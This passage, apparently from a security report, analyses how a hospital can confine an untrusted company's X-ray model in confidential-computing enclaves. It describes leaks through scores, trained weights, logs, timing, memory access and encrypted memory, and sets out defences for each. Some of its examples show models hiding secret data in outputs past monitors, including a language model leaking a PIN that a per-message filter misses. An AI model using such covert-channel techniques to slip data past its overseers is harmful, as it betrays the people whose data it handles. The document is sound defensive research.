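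Ghosn and colleagues tested this arrangement with a Llama 3.2 language model on an ordinary processor. It ran about 2% slower than on plain Linux and ten times as fast as in an SGX enclave on the same machine. The SGX comparison favors this arrangement because that older chip gave enclaves only 94 megabytes of fast protected memory.

The 2% figure also leaves out memory encryption. The prototype runs on processors without confidential-computing features, so someone with access to the memory chips could read both the model and the X-rays. The researchers exclude physical attacks and suggest adding hardware encryption later. Until then, Tyche would be a poor choice for a server in the hospital's own computer room, where the company is most exposed to physical attacks. An operator also has to install the monitor before anything else runs, so a cloud customer cannot add it alone.

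### What joins the trusted computing base

Every design here relies on the processor, its firmware and a working attestation system. The table lists the main software that each one adds.

| Design | What confines the model code | Software that must work correctly | Is the guest kernel trusted? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ryoan | Verified machine code inside SGX | Native Client and Ryoan's own code | There is none |
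| CITADEL++ | Linux accounts and namespaces | Public service code and start-up software | Yes |
| Continuum | gVisor | gVisor and the encryption proxy | Yes |
| 2cVM | WebAssembly | WebAssembly runtime and the code that enforces the manifest | Yes |
| Cabin | A lower privilege level | Proxy kernel | Yes |
| Erebor | A monitor inside the virtual machine | The monitor and Intel's TDX module | No |
| Tyche | A monitor beneath the hypervisor | The monitor and its boot software | By the hospital, but not by the company |

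Tyche's monitor has about 10,000 lines of code, so a thorough review is realistic. The Linux kernel is far too large for the hospital to review, so in five of these designs, including Tyche, the hospital has to rely on the kernel's developers and on timely updates.

However, adding a layer to the software that must work helps when it stands in front of an existing layer. Continuum adds gVisor, for example, which an attacker usually has to break before reaching the kernel. Adding a layer hurts when a flaw in it is enough to let data out, as with an encryption proxy that sends an image unencrypted.

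## Leaking data through the permitted outputs

The sandboxed model process has one output channel, which carries 56 bytes for each X-ray. The company's model determines all 56, so those bytes could contain hidden facts about the patient even if the sandbox worked perfectly.

### Who reads the scores

Only the hospital receives the scores, so the company can't read a fact hidden in a score's fourth decimal place until someone passes the score on. Honest staff might do so, for example if a radiologist who doubts a result sends the company a support file containing the scores, or if a research group publishes a spreadsheet that lists them patient by patient. The company might also have an accomplice in the hospital, or at a firm whose software reads the hospital's records. Copying a list of scores attracts less suspicion than copying a folder of X-rays. Scores also stay in medical records for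 years, so a leak can happen after the contract ends.

### How much an answer can carry

An output with N possible values carries at most log₂ N bits. One bit is enough to answer a yes-or-no question, and 33 bits are enough to identify one person among eight billion.

Take a general image classifier with 1,000 classes. If it returns a 32-bit number for every class, one output carries at most 32,000 bits. If it returns only the likeliest class, the limit is log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits. A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels, with three 8-bit values per pixel, holds 224 × 224 × 3 × 8 = 1,204,224 bits. Moving that image out would take:

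- 38 full outputs, if the model used every bit;
- 151 outputs, if it used only the 8 lowest-order bits of each number, which change a score by about 0.003% at most;
- about 121,000 outputs, if only labels left the sandbox.

A summary statistic reveals far less. For example, a model's accuracy over 10,000 images has 10,001 possible values, so it reveals at most 13.3 bits about the whole collection.

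The same limit applies to the company's monthly billing count if the public code counts only the images that the model scored successfully. A malicious model could then be built to fail for certain patients to change the total. The service can prevent this by counting the images that the hospital submits, because the model cannot affect that number.

For the X-ray service, the capacity depends heavily on the format of the scores.

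| What leaves for one X-ray | Most it can carry |
|---|---|
| Fourteen unrestricted 32-bit numbers | 448 bits |
| Fourteen 32-bit numbers between 0 and 1 | about 420 bits |
| Fourteen whole percentages | 93 bits |
| Fourteen yes-or-no answers | 14 bits |
| The likeliest finding only | 3.8 bits |

Checking that each score lies between 0 and 1 barely helps, because about a billion different 32-bit numbers lie in that range.

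A greyscale X-ray of 224 × 224 pixels holds 401,408 bits, which would fill 896 unrestricted outputs. The admission check bans random-number operators and the model keeps no state between runs, so scoring the same image again produces the same scores and leaks nothing new. Leaking more of the image requires a slightly different input or a different model from the company. Both can happen in ordinary use. Some services score several shifted or rotated copies of an image and average the results, and a hospital might rescore its archive whenever the company releases a new version.

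Raw image size also overstates how much data a thief needs to leak. A company that only wants to know whether a patient has a certain condition needs a single bit, and a thief who wants whole images can compress them first. In *Data Exfiltration by Compression Attack*, Li, Ayache and Delingette (2025) trained a neural network to compress medical scans. The compressed abdominal CT scans were about 67 times smaller than the files produced by gzip, a standard lossless tool, and the reconstructions were hard to tell from the originals. The compressed brain MRI scans were about eight times smaller than the gzip files.

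### Hiding a second answer in the scores

In the closest experiment to the X-ray case, Malekzadeh, Borovykh and Gündüz (*Honest-but-Curious Nets*, 2021) trained classifiers that did their stated job and also encoded a second, secret attribute of the image in the output. Their attacker supplies the model and later sees its outputs, but never the image.

Their simplest construction combines two classifiers. Suppose that one detects pneumonia and the other detects a secret attribute, and that each gives 1 for yes and 0 for no. The combined model returns

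score = 0.8 × pneumonia + 0.2 × secret

The four possible scores are 0, 0.2, 0.8 and 1. A doctor who treats any score above 0.5 as pneumonia is right every time, and anyone who knows the formula can work out both attributes from the score. Real scores vary more smoothly, so the researchers also trained single networks whose scores both give the diagnosis and reveal the second attribute.

The tests of these networks used photographs of celebrities, and the stated task was to detect smiles. A standard classifier did this with about 92% accuracy. The table shows how well a second network could recover the hidden attribute from the classifier's two raw scores.

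| Hidden attribute | Read from a standard classifier | Read from a leaking classifier | Smile accuracy of the leaking classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Male or not | 68.2% | 97.2% | 92.4% |
| Mouth open | 79.6% | 93.4% | 91.8% |
| Heavy makeup | 61.0% | 88.6% | 92.1% |
| Wavy hair | 57.9% | 76.7% | 92.2% |

An accuracy test would not expose any of these classifiers. About two-thirds of the people pictured are women, so the 68.2% for sex is little better than always guessing "woman". An ordinary classifier therefore leaks very little by accident.

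A chest X-ray classifier could leak a patient's race in a similar way. Malekzadeh and colleagues cite research in which neural networks detected race from chest X-rays, which clinicians can barely do. The attack works even when users can read the entire model, which weakens the case for having an independent examiner certify it. Leaking classifiers tend to give less decisive scores than standard ones, but the supplier can remove much of that difference through training.

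If several hospitals shared the service, the scores could also carry one hospital's data to another. Many services process several users' inputs in one batch to use the hardware more efficiently. In *Architectural Backdoors for Within-Batch Data Stealing and Model Inference Manipulation*, Küchler, Petrov and colleagues (2025) edited the ONNX graphs of language models so that a prompt beginning with a secret command copied another user's answer into the attacker's. The edit took only a handful of operators. In another version, the attacker made the model repeat the victim's prompt in its answer to the victim.

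Küchler and colleagues also built a tool that traces data through the graph and can prove that no user's input affects another user's output. They ran it on public models and found more than 200 that unintentionally let one user's input affect another's output. The cause was dynamic quantization, which rounds numbers on a scale that the model calculates as it runs. If the whole batch shares one scale, each input slightly affects the outputs for the others. The X-ray service avoids the problem because its admission check fixes the input at one image.

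### Output controls and what they cost

The public code can reduce the capacity of the scores before it passes them on. A release function for the X-ray service might look like this:

```
def release(scores):
    require(len(scores) == 14)
    require(all(0 <= s <= 1 for s in scores))
    return [round(100 * s) for s in scores]
```

The second check also rejects "not a number", a special value with millions of possible bit patterns that a model could use to encode data. The last line converts each score to a whole percentage, which discards any data hidden in the low-order digits.

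**Rounding** scores to whole percentages hardly reduces their usefulness to the hospital, since no doctor would treat a score of 0.7312 differently from one of 0.7314. It also makes the model slightly harder to copy. But 93 bits remain, and the company can still hide a message in the rounded scores. Rounding doesn't change the scores 0, 0.2, 0.8 and 1 in the example above.

Malekzadeh and colleagues provide some evidence that a narrower output leaks less. In one test, the stated task was to sort people into two age groups, and the hidden attribute was race, in five categories. An attacker who saw both raw scores identified race correctly 72.5% of the time. Converting the scores to probabilities, which leaves only one independent number, reduced this to 53.8%. The figure for a standard classifier was 44.7%.

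**Returning only labels** would reduce the four scores in the example to two answers, "pneumonia" or "no pneumonia". To leak a secret, the model would then have to give some wrong answers, which the hospital might notice. A careful company would avoid this by changing only borderline answers, or by hiding the secret in answers about a rare finding that doctors expect to be unreliable. Returning only labels would also be a considerable loss for the hospital, which could no longer sort its waiting list by urgency or choose its own threshold for a second reading.

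**Minimum group sizes** suit statistics that leave the hospital. The service might publish an average only if it covers at least ten patients. This does little against a malicious model, which could score nine patients 0 and put a coded number in the tenth patient's score, so that the average would reveal the code. Counting yes-or-no answers is safer, but someone who sees the counts for a group of 40 patients and for the same group without one patient can subtract to learn that patient's result.

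**Limits on repeated runs** stop the model from leaking an image one part at a time. The public code could keep a hash of each image and refuse to score it twice with the same model. A hash won't catch a copy that differs by one pixel, so the hospital should also control which program prepares the images. With these limits, the hospital gives up the accuracy it might gain by averaging the results from several versions of an image, and has to restrict how often it rescores old ones.

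**Human checking** is the usual practice in trusted research environments, where approved researchers analyse sensitive data on a closed system and staff inspect each result before it leaves. It works best when a study produces only a few tables. Checking 10,000 sets of scores at ten seconds each would take about 28 hours, and the checker would have little chance of spotting hidden data. *Don't Trust the AI Ecosystem* (Kim, Takahashi and colleagues, 2026) warns that audits in these environments look for copied files but not for data encoded in a model. In the same paper, 93.3% of people asked to use training software containing a hidden data-stealing routine missed it, even though they had readable source code, which someone checking scores would not have.

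Outputs are harder to check when they are text. In *LLMs Leak Secrets Through Unrelated Outputs* (2026), a language model had a secret PIN in its context and wrote answers on other subjects, without being asked to encode the PIN. The researchers discarded every answer that contained the PIN or a near match, then used the same model to calculate how likely the remaining answers were for each possible PIN. Together, these likelihoods identified the correct PIN. A proxy that checks messages one at a time for forbidden words would have allowed all the remaining answers.

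### Differential privacy

The controls above limit how much can leave, but none of them limits what the released figures reveal about one patient. Differential privacy does, by adding random noise. Let D and D′ be two collections of records that differ only in one person's record, and let M be the procedure that produces a result. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible results,

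Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

A smaller ε gives stronger protection, and δ is a small allowance for failure. With ε = 1 and δ = 0, adding or removing a patient can make any result at most 2.72 times as likely. If someone thought there was a 1% chance that the patient's record was in the collection, seeing the result could raise that estimate to at most 2.7%. People can still learn facts about the group as a whole, such as how common pneumonia was in March.

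Suppose the hospital wants to publish how many patients had a positive result for pneumonia. Each patient changes the count by at most 1, so the public code can add noise from a Laplace distribution with scale 1/ε. With ε = 0.5, the typical error is about 3 patients, which hardly matters for a count of 200 but makes a count of 3 unreliable. The differential privacy guarantee holds even if the model is malicious, as long as the public code turns each patient's result into a 0 or a 1 and the model scores each patient separately.

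Repeated releases weaken the protection because their ε values add up. For a patient who appears in twelve monthly counts, the total is ε = 6, so some combinations of results could be about 400 times as likely with the patient's data as without it.

Differential privacy suits the scores as poorly as CITADEL++'s noise did, because a healthy patient and a sick one would have to get nearly the same answer. With ε = 1, a rule that was equally accurate for "yes" and "no" could give the model's true answer at most 73% of the time. No hospital would accept that, so differential privacy is better suited to statistics and reports that leave the hospital.

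Preventing someone from rebuilding a whole record takes less noise than hiding a single fact about it. *Reconstructing Training Data with Informed Adversaries* (2022) proves, under mild conditions on what the attacker already knows, that reconstruction fails if ε grows more slowly than the number of values in the record. An X-ray has 50,176 pixels, which suggests that even a fairly large ε could protect the picture. But the result does not give a safe ε for any particular image, and a diagnosis can leak at a much smaller ε than a picture can.

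The US standards agency NIST describes differential privacy as relatively mature but warns that a lack of standards makes it harder to use well. It gives the example of a vendor who promises that nobody could be re-identified. NIST's *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025) would help a hospital judge such claims and understand what a supplier's ε covers.

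### When a trained model leaves the enclave

The company may later offer to train its model further on the hospital's images inside the enclave. The updated model would then go back to the company, and it could carry out far more data than the scores. A model with eight million 32-bit weights holds 256 million bits.

*Machine Learning Models that Remember Too Much* (Song, Ristenpart and Shmatikov, 2017) shows how a supplier of training code who never sees the training data can hide it in the model, then extract it after receiving the finished model. One method writes the data into the lowest-order bits of the weights, which hardly affect accuracy. Another adds a term to the training objective that pushes the weights to resemble the data. One text classifier leaked 70% of its 10,000 training documents without any loss of accuracy.

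Song and colleagues also showed that a model can leak secrets through its answers even when its weights are hidden. They added artificial images to the training set, and each image's label encoded one bit of the secret. The attacker later submitted the same images and read the bits from the model's answers. They recovered 17 complete faces this way from a model that answered only "male" or "female". At one bit per query, an 8-bit greyscale picture of 50 × 50 pixels takes 20,000 queries, so the defence has to limit the number of queries as well as the size of each answer.

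Medical images are much larger, but better compression has made up for that. Li, Ayache and Delingette stored compressed scans in half the bits of each weight and saw no noticeable damage to the model. They estimate that a 300-megabyte model could carry at least 100 scans. Adding random noise to the weights destroyed the compressed scans. An attacker who expected the noise could use a more noise-resistant encoding, but this made each compressed CT scan about 40 times as large, so a model of about 626 megabytes could carry only four. Enough noise to stop this too would have seriously damaged the model.

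Li, Ayache and Delingette propose that the data owner continue the training until every weight has changed substantially. More recent work makes ordinary retraining look less reliable as a defence. GradLock, an attack by Kim and colleagues, writes images into selected weights before training starts and prevents training from changing those weights, so the rest of the network learns to work around them. In tests with images of digits, faces and everyday objects, Kim and colleagues recovered the images almost perfectly in under a second, and the images survived fine-tuning and two common ways of shrinking a model. Li and colleagues' procedure is stricter than ordinary fine-tuning, however, because it rejects a model if any weight stays unchanged.

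Secrets other than training data can leak in the same way. In *(A)iSpy* (2026), compromised software hides a developer's private training settings in a model by slightly adjusting its largest weights. A partner who has the released model can work out which weights to read. A second channel carries the settings in the model's answers.

*DLBOX* (Hur, Kim and colleagues, 2025) concludes that no system can completely prevent leakage through permitted outputs. A training program takes records and returns a model. It could instead return one of the records, or set one bit to show whether a certain patient is in the data. Rules can forbid these obvious cases, but a useful model has to depend on its training data, so the developer who receives the model also receives some information about that data.

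DLBOX therefore tries to allow only ordinary training. It keeps the data in a separate confidential virtual machine, and the developer's code can only request operations on them. Every record must be prepared in the same way and contribute to each update, and the model's error must be calculated with the same formula for every record. These rules stop a developer from singling out one patient's data for the model to memorise.

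The researchers compared DLBOX with weaker controls on 15,000 chest X-rays. They counted an image as leaked if the copy roughly resembled the original and could still be classified correctly by another model.

| What the data owner enforces | Best remaining attack | X-rays leaked per returned model |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Copy the files | 15,000 |
| The file must be a model | Encode images in its bits | 1,853 |
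| The model must also be accurate | Train it to memorise images | 53 |
| Deliberate memorising is also banned | Rebuild images from training updates | 1 |
| DLBOX's rules | Rebuild images from the finished model | about 0 |

The third row looks too optimistic. Hur and colleagues assume that an accuracy test stops developers from encoding images in the model's bits, but Song and colleagues, and later Li, Ayache and Delingette, did this without a noticeable loss of accuracy. Hur and colleagues also entered zeros for attacks that they reasoned DLBOX's rules would block. They acknowledge that a developer who already knows part of a record can extract the rest by writing code that ignores every other record. DLBOX added 4% to training time on average and 38% in the worst case.

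Leakage is easier to limit during inference than during training, because the argument that it is unavoidable assumes the developer receives something the data have shaped. In the X-ray service, the weights never change, and the enclave's copy of the model can be deleted when the contract ends. The company receives only a count that the public code calculates. Even if the hospital later passed on every score, the scores would carry at most 93 bits per patient as whole percentages, or 14 as yes-or-no answers. If the hospital agrees to further training, it should assume that some of its images could leave with the new model.

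### Logs and debugging output

The error log can also leak data, since free text can include part of an image. Replacing the text with a fixed list of error codes helps, but the amount that can leak still grows with the number of entries. With eight codes and one entry per image, a model that could control which errors it produced could send 3 bits per patient, or 30,000 bits over 10,000 images. If the log reports only how often each code occurred, the limit for the whole month falls to 81 bits. The company's engineers would still see that something was wrong, but they couldn't tell which images had caused it.

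Engineers often need more than that, especially when developing a model on data they are not allowed to see. Bing, Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *INTCC*, built a system for this. The engineer's commands run in one part of the enclave, and the data stay in another. When the engineer asks for a calculation, the system returns a "handle", a random name for the result. The engineer can use the handle in further commands but cannot see the result itself.

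Every value has one of five labels, which record what must happen before it can leave:

1. **High:** raw data, which must stay inside.
2. **Transformation:** data that need masking or the removal of names.
3. **Aggregation:** results that the system must first combine across many records.
4. **Noise:** combined results that still need differential privacy.
5. **Low:** values that may leave.

A calculation's result takes the most restrictive label among its inputs. Only approved functions, such as those that remove names or add noise, can lower a label. Only values labelled "low" can leave as readable data. The system also blocks network connections and writing to the host's files, so there is only one output channel to monitor.

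In tests, Bing and colleagues tried to print sensitive data, save them to a file and send them over the network, and the system blocked every attempt. The figures it did release were still useful. An engineer checking the lengths of 2,000 news articles received a noisy 90th percentile of 1,556 tokens instead of the true 1,539, and would have chosen the same setting with either number. With the system in place, fine-tuning language models on 1,000 examples took about 4.5% longer, and data analysis took 6% to 17% longer.

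Its name-removal function found 95.6% of the sensitive items in a test collection, missing about one in 23. It missed about one in seven references to times. Because the system labels the cleaned text "low", it can approve the release of anything the function misses. A hospital should not rely on this function to let the company preview medical reports. The risk does not arise for a service that logs only fixed codes.

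The labels also track only values, so a program could still leak data through its running time or whether it finishes. Bing and colleagues leave those channels to other defences.

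## Leaking data through timing, traffic and shared hardware

Rounded scores and a log that only counts error codes leave the model little room to hide data in its answers. But an outsider may still learn something about the X-ray by measuring how long the model runs, how it reads and writes memory, or how it uses the processor it shares with the operator's software. *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) described this problem long before enclaves existed.

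### The confinement problem

Lampson imagines a customer who gives private data to a service, possibly a proprietary program, and wants to stop it from passing the data to the service's owner. Leaks are harder to detect than wrong answers because they usually leave no evidence. The hospital's radiologists, for example, would notice bad pneumonia scores but not a pattern in the running times that leaked data.

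The service could write the data to a file that its owner can read, or hide it in a message that the customer permits, such as the bill. It could also use what Lampson named a covert channel. For example, a program might alternate between calculating and reading from disk, so that another program on the same computer can detect the machine speeding up and slowing down. In the X-ray service, the sandbox blocks the files and the public code protects the bill by counting the images itself, but neither measure affects the covert channel.

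Lampson proposed letting the customer specify the program's externally visible behavior and having the operating system enforce it by slowing the program down or adding unnecessary disk reads. He warned that enforcement could take a lot of resources, and that limiting how fast a covert channel can carry data might take fewer. According to lecture slides from Purdue University, Lipner replied in 1975 that closing covert channels seemed to impose an unreasonable performance penalty.

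Even an honest model can leak information through a side channel, because it can leave traces that depend on the image. In a covert channel, a malicious model sends the information deliberately. Most published measurements are of honest programs. A malicious model could make its traces much easier to read, so these measurements probably understate what a company and an accomplice at the operator could do together.

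### One bit per image

Suppose a malicious model takes 40 milliseconds to score most images and 60 milliseconds when the patient has tuberculosis. Anyone who can time it learns one bit per image. At ten images a second, that comes to

10 × 86,400 = 864,000 bits, or 108 kilobytes, a day.

Using more than two distinguishable running times would leak more data per image, while noise reduces the rate. With two equally common running times, a listener who misreads one signal in ten learns about 0.53 bits per image on average, or 57 kilobytes a day.

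The model keeps nothing between runs, so each bit it leaks can only be about the image it is scoring at that moment, and these 108 kilobytes do not form a stolen file. Sending a whole 224 × 224 X-ray at ten bits a second would take about eleven hours, and the sender would have to keep the image in memory throughout. A hijacked runtime could do this if the service never restarted it.

A hospital that takes 500 chest X-rays a day would leak only 500 bits a day, but those bits could reveal which patients have tuberculosis if the listener can match each bit to a patient, perhaps from appointment times.

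The company cannot tell from key requests and a monthly count how long an image took to process, so it needs an accomplice at the operator or someone on the network who can see an encrypted image go in and an encrypted reply come out. It could also rent another virtual machine on the same physical server, but getting one there would take luck or the operator's help. If the hospital runs the machine in its own building, the observer has to be someone on its staff or an intruder in its network.

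### Why an ONNX model's running time can depend on the image

With several ONNX operators, the amount of work the runtime does depends on the data. According to ONNX's *If* page, the two branches may return tensors of different shapes, which changes the amount of work in every later step. *Loop* can collect a value from each repetition, according to its page, so the size of the result can depend on how often the loop ran.

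The admission check for the X-ray model already rejects these operators and fixes the number of multiplications, but the same number of multiplications can take different amounts of time. In 32-bit arithmetic, numbers smaller than about 10⁻³⁸ have a special "subnormal" form that some processors handle much more slowly. A model that produced many of these numbers for certain images would run longer on those images.

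| Feature | What depends on the image | Countermeasure |
|---|---|---|
| `If` and `Loop` | Which operators run, and how often | Refuse both |
| Operators such as `NonZero`, which lists the positions of non-zero values | The size of later tensors | Refuse them and require fixed shapes |
| Table look-ups such as `Gather` | Which memory addresses the runtime reads | Refuse them, or use a look-up with a fixed access pattern |
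| Subnormal numbers | The time some multiplications take | Have the runtime treat them as zero |
| Skipping zeros to save time | Which weights the runtime reads | Switch the feature off |
| Branches inside the runtime's own code | Which instructions the processor executes | Use code without such branches |

The public code can hide any remaining variation by sending every reply at a fixed deadline, as Ryoan's designers proposed:

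```
start  = now()
scores = run_model(image, stop_after = 2 seconds)
wait_until(start + 2 seconds)
send(fixed_size_reply(scores or "failed"))
```

With a two-second deadline, one process can score at most 1,800 images an hour, which is far more than one hospital is likely to need. If the model misses the deadline, the public code stops it and sends an encrypted failure message of the usual size, so only the hospital learns of the failure.

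A network observer can still see how many images the hospital sends, and when. To hide this, the hospital and the enclave could use traffic shaping, where they exchange one fixed-size message every two seconds and fill it with random-looking data when there is no image to score. This uses little bandwidth if the images are small.

Padding protects much less against the operator. A waiting program normally lets the processor go idle, and the hypervisor can detect this because it schedules the virtual machine's processors. The public code could keep the processor busy until the deadline, but an empty loop uses memory differently from a neural network, so the operator might still be able to tell when the real work stopped.

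### Reading a diagnosis from memory accesses

*Privado* (Grover, Tople and colleagues, 2018) showed how much an operator could learn without measuring timing. In its opening example, which is close to the X-ray case, a medical company wants to sell hospitals the use of a secret model that finds diseases in radiological images.

One study examined two networks, one trained on handwritten digits (MNIST) and one on small colour photographs in ten classes (CIFAR-10). Both networks use ReLU, a common step that replaces negative numbers with zero. The Torch library implemented ReLU with a branch that wrote to memory only when it had to replace a number. Anyone who could follow the program's memory accesses in an SGX enclave could therefore tell which numbers had become zero.

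The operator's attack takes three steps:

1. It poses as a customer, submits up to 10,000 images of its own and records the memory accesses for each one.
2. It trains a simple classifier to predict the network's answer from the accesses in the last one or two ReLU layers.
3. It applies the classifier to the accesses that another customer's encrypted image causes.

The classifier correctly identified 97% of the MNIST images and 71% of the CIFAR-10 images, compared with 99% and 79% for the networks themselves, so the operator did nearly as well as the customer. Grover and colleagues call this a worst case because the operator sees every memory address the program uses. In the X-ray service, the operator also could not submit its own images without help, which a malicious company could provide by running its model on its own X-rays.

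Removing the branches didn't slow the models much, because matrix multiplication, which makes up more than 90% of the computation, already uses the same addresses for every image. Grover and colleagues replaced the remaining branches with an instruction that behaves the same way whether or not it changes the number. Their system generates the enclave's code automatically from an ONNX model, and it added an average of 17.18% to the running time across 11 networks. It does not hide differences in timing.

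ReLU may no longer be the main concern, because some newer compilers use a single "maximum" instruction for it. Sigmoid, which the X-ray model uses to produce its final scores, needs closer checking. Grover and colleagues consider it safe because its formula has no branches, but *Activation Functions Considered Harmful* (2025) reports that many popular frameworks and maths libraries access memory in ways that depend on the input when they compute activation functions.

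### Newer measurements on Intel TDX

Confidential virtual machines are still vulnerable to these attacks. Intel TDX prevents the host from accessing the tables that map an enclave's memory, but the host can still temporarily block individual pages. When the enclave touches a blocked page, the processor notifies the host. *TDXRay* (Hornetz, Yavarzadeh and colleagues, 2026) combined these notifications with measurements of the shared cache to track memory accesses in 64-byte units.

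The method recovered prompts sent to language models. The tokenizer looks up each piece of a prompt in a table, so the addresses it reads reveal the words. For 500 questions, the recovered text was on average 91.5% similar to the original with Llama 3.2 and 94.2% with Gemma 3, after another language model cleaned it up. More than half the questions were recovered perfectly. In a second test on 500 invented customer profiles, the method recovered complete credit card details from 79.2% of the profiles with Llama and 93.6% with Gemma. The attacker first needed about six hours to locate Llama's table, using its own prompts. Moving the model to a GPU would not help, because the tokenizer usually stays on the CPU.

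Hornetz and colleagues also tested a table with the same access pattern for every word. Each look-up took 52 to 369 times as long, but still only microseconds. *OTRO* (2026) likewise proposes a tokenizer that hides which entries it reads. Intel says in its *TDXRay* (2026) announcement that software inside the enclave can prevent the attack if developers follow Intel's guidance, so whoever writes the public code has to do this work. An X-ray classifier has no tokenizer, so this particular attack doesn't apply to it.

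*SparSEEty* (Jo, Park and colleagues, 2026) attacked PowerInfer, which runs language models faster by skipping the weights of neurons that are inactive for the current word. The host can see which weights the enclave reads and infer the text from them. Watching 100 neurons was enough to recover prompts and answers with BLEU scores above 0.95, where 1 means a perfect match. The attack slowed the service by only 3.7% to 7.2%, so a customer might not notice it.

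The attacker needs a copy of the model's weights but does not need to send any prompts. Keeping the X-ray model secret would therefore stop an operator acting alone, but not one working with the company, which already has the weights. The simplest defence is to stop skipping neurons. The model may then take up to twice as long to run, although a small classifier can still be fast enough. *When Agents Handle Secrets*, a survey from May 2026, says that nobody has yet systematically studied side channels specific to language models in enclaves, so other optimisations may leak data in similar ways.

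Two further attacks weaken TDX more generally. Intel had added a defence against single-stepping, in which the host interrupts an enclave after every instruction to observe its effects. *TDXploit* made single-stepping possible again, with an accuracy above 99.99%. *TELESCOPE* (Rauscher, Weissteiner and Gruss, 2026) used the performance counters of a sibling core to read memory from a TDX machine at 52.6 bits a second. At that rate, copying one 224 × 224 X-ray would take about two hours. If a service deleted each image within seconds, an attacker could copy only a small part of it, but could still copy a 256-bit encryption key in about five seconds.

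### Reconstructing X-rays from encrypted memory on AMD

A model with fixed running times and fixed memory addresses can still leak information about its input through encrypted memory. AMD's SEV encrypts memory in 16-byte blocks, and the same contents at the same address always produce the same ciphertext. If the host can read the ciphertext before and after the enclave writes to a block, it can tell whether the contents changed. Neural networks often write zeros over zeros because ReLU produces many zeros, and their positions depend on the input image.

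In *CIPHERSTEAL*, Yuan, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a system to turn this pattern back into a picture. One of their tests used chest X-rays and a classifier for 14 diseases, which is almost exactly the company's product. The attacker could submit its own X-rays while preparing the attack, but had either only healthy examples or examples of seven of the diseases. The table shows the results for patients' images when the network ran in PyTorch and when it was compiled with a tool called Glow.

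| Program and the attacker's own X-rays | Same diagnosis as the original | Closest match is the right patient's image |
|---|---|---|
| PyTorch, healthy only | 68.8% | 55.4% |
| PyTorch, seven diseases | 77.1% | 63.9% |
| Glow, healthy only | 78.1% | 66.5% |
| Glow, seven diseases | 90.1% | 84.5% |

The middle column shows how often the classifier gave the reconstructed image the same diagnosis as the original. Guessing among 14 diseases would be right about 7% of the time. For the last column, the researchers compared each reconstruction with 100 X-rays that shared the diagnosis, including the original. Guessing would find the original 1% of the time, so the results in this column show that the reconstructions contain much more information about the patient than the diagnosis.

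Yuan and colleagues could not run the necessary monitoring tool on current AMD firmware, so they recorded the memory writes for these tests with an instrumentation program. The results therefore do not come from a complete attack on an AMD machine. A real attacker would probably miss some writes, but other tests still worked well when the record contained only one write in 64.

This channel is especially useful to a malicious company. Using only permitted operators, the company could build a model that encodes part of an image in the positions of zeros in its intermediate results. Neither the admission check nor the fixed deadline would prevent this. For sparse language models, *Relocate-Vote* (Yan, Huang and colleagues, 2025) also used ciphertexts to recover information about the words.

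On Intel TDX, the memory controller returns a fixed pattern instead of ciphertext when host software tries to read an enclave's memory, so an attacker would have to tap the memory hardware. Before choosing an AMD machine, the hospital should check whether the machine can also hide ciphertexts from the host.

### Confidential graphics processors

*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) reports that NVIDIA's confidential mode encrypts commands, data moving to and from the graphics processor, and traffic between graphics processors. Encryption hides the contents, but not necessarily the timing or amount of data.

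*Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025) measured timing leaks on the path between a confidential virtual machine and the controller inside the graphics processor. The researchers timed 4,394 transfers of 8 to 4,096 bytes over the life of one virtual machine. The largest took noticeably longer, so an observer could estimate their size. The paper recommends handling every transfer in constant time or adding random delays.

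Links between graphics processors can also leak information. *NVBleed* (2025) found that one virtual machine on Google's cloud could detect another's use of NVIDIA's link, partly from the delays when both used it at once. In the main cloud test, the researchers identified which 3D character a program was drawing with an F1 score (a combined measure of missed and false identifications) above 88%. Encrypting the link would not remove these delays.

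The X-ray service is easier to protect against these leaks than most. Its images and scores always have the same size, so transfer sizes need not vary. Its small model needs only one graphics processor, so there is no traffic between graphics processors to observe.

### IOValve: enforcement on a separate computer

All defences so far try to hide activity on hardware that the model shares with the operator's software. Lee and colleagues consider this hopeless for large computations because too many parts are shared and researchers keep finding new channels. Reserving processor cores for the enclave removes many known channels, but the enclave still shares other hardware. IOValve, their system, instead gives the untrusted software a whole physical machine and controls the only cable that leaves it.

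The control program runs on a data processing unit, a network card with its own processor, memory and operating system. Cloud companies already use such cards to manage their servers. IOValve works as follows:

1. The data owner verifies the card by attestation and installs the control program on it.
2. The card restarts the main machine with the software that the data owner has chosen, and becomes its only network connection.
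3. When the main machine wants to send data, it leaves them in a buffer in its own memory. The card checks the buffer at regular intervals and copies the data into memory that the main machine cannot reach.
4. At each fixed interval, the card sends one encrypted packet of fixed size. If it has no data to send, it sends a dummy packet.
5. The receiving card decrypts the packets, throws away the dummies and passes the real data to its own machine.

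The card accepts connections only from the data owner's computer and from other machines on an approved list. It keeps those connections open, because opening and closing them could also carry a signal. Someone recording the traffic sees a steady stream of random-looking packets, whether the software is working, idle or trying to leak a file.

The copying in step 3 prevents a less obvious leak. If the network card read directly from the main machine's memory, malicious software could overload that memory and delay the packets. Lee and colleagues tested this by sending small messages while a program on the main machine used as much memory bandwidth as it could. The average round trip rose from 6.06 to 8.75 microseconds in an ordinary arrangement, but only from 7.04 to 7.09 with IOValve's separate memory. Overloading the connection between the machine and the card lengthened the round trip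 by 20% in the ordinary arrangement and 0.85% with IOValve.

The researchers conclude that IOValve resists these channels, but their figures allow for a faint remaining signal. They compared the delays with and without overload using a statistic that is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for completely separate ones. The ordinary arrangement scored almost 1, and IOValve scored 0.069 and 0.09. With 1,000 independent measurements of each kind, chance would produce a value above about 0.06 only one time in twenty if the distributions were identical. Lampson warned that a suitable code can send a message through any nonzero effect, however small. However, the tests did not include the fixed sending schedule, which should hide most of the remaining signal.

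In tests of the network alone, fixed traffic raised the delay for each message by at least 77% and cut throughput by between 17% and 39%. Complete applications slowed much less because they spend most of their time computing.

| Application | Cost of IOValve |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning Llama 3, with 8 or 70 billion parameters | 2.1% to 4.1% more time |
| Batch inference with Llama 3 8B, at its fastest setting | 1.4% lower throughput |
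| Batch inference at other batch sizes | 0.2% to 8.5% lower throughput |
| Training and fine-tuning a model of molecular motion | 3.4% and 5.1% more time |

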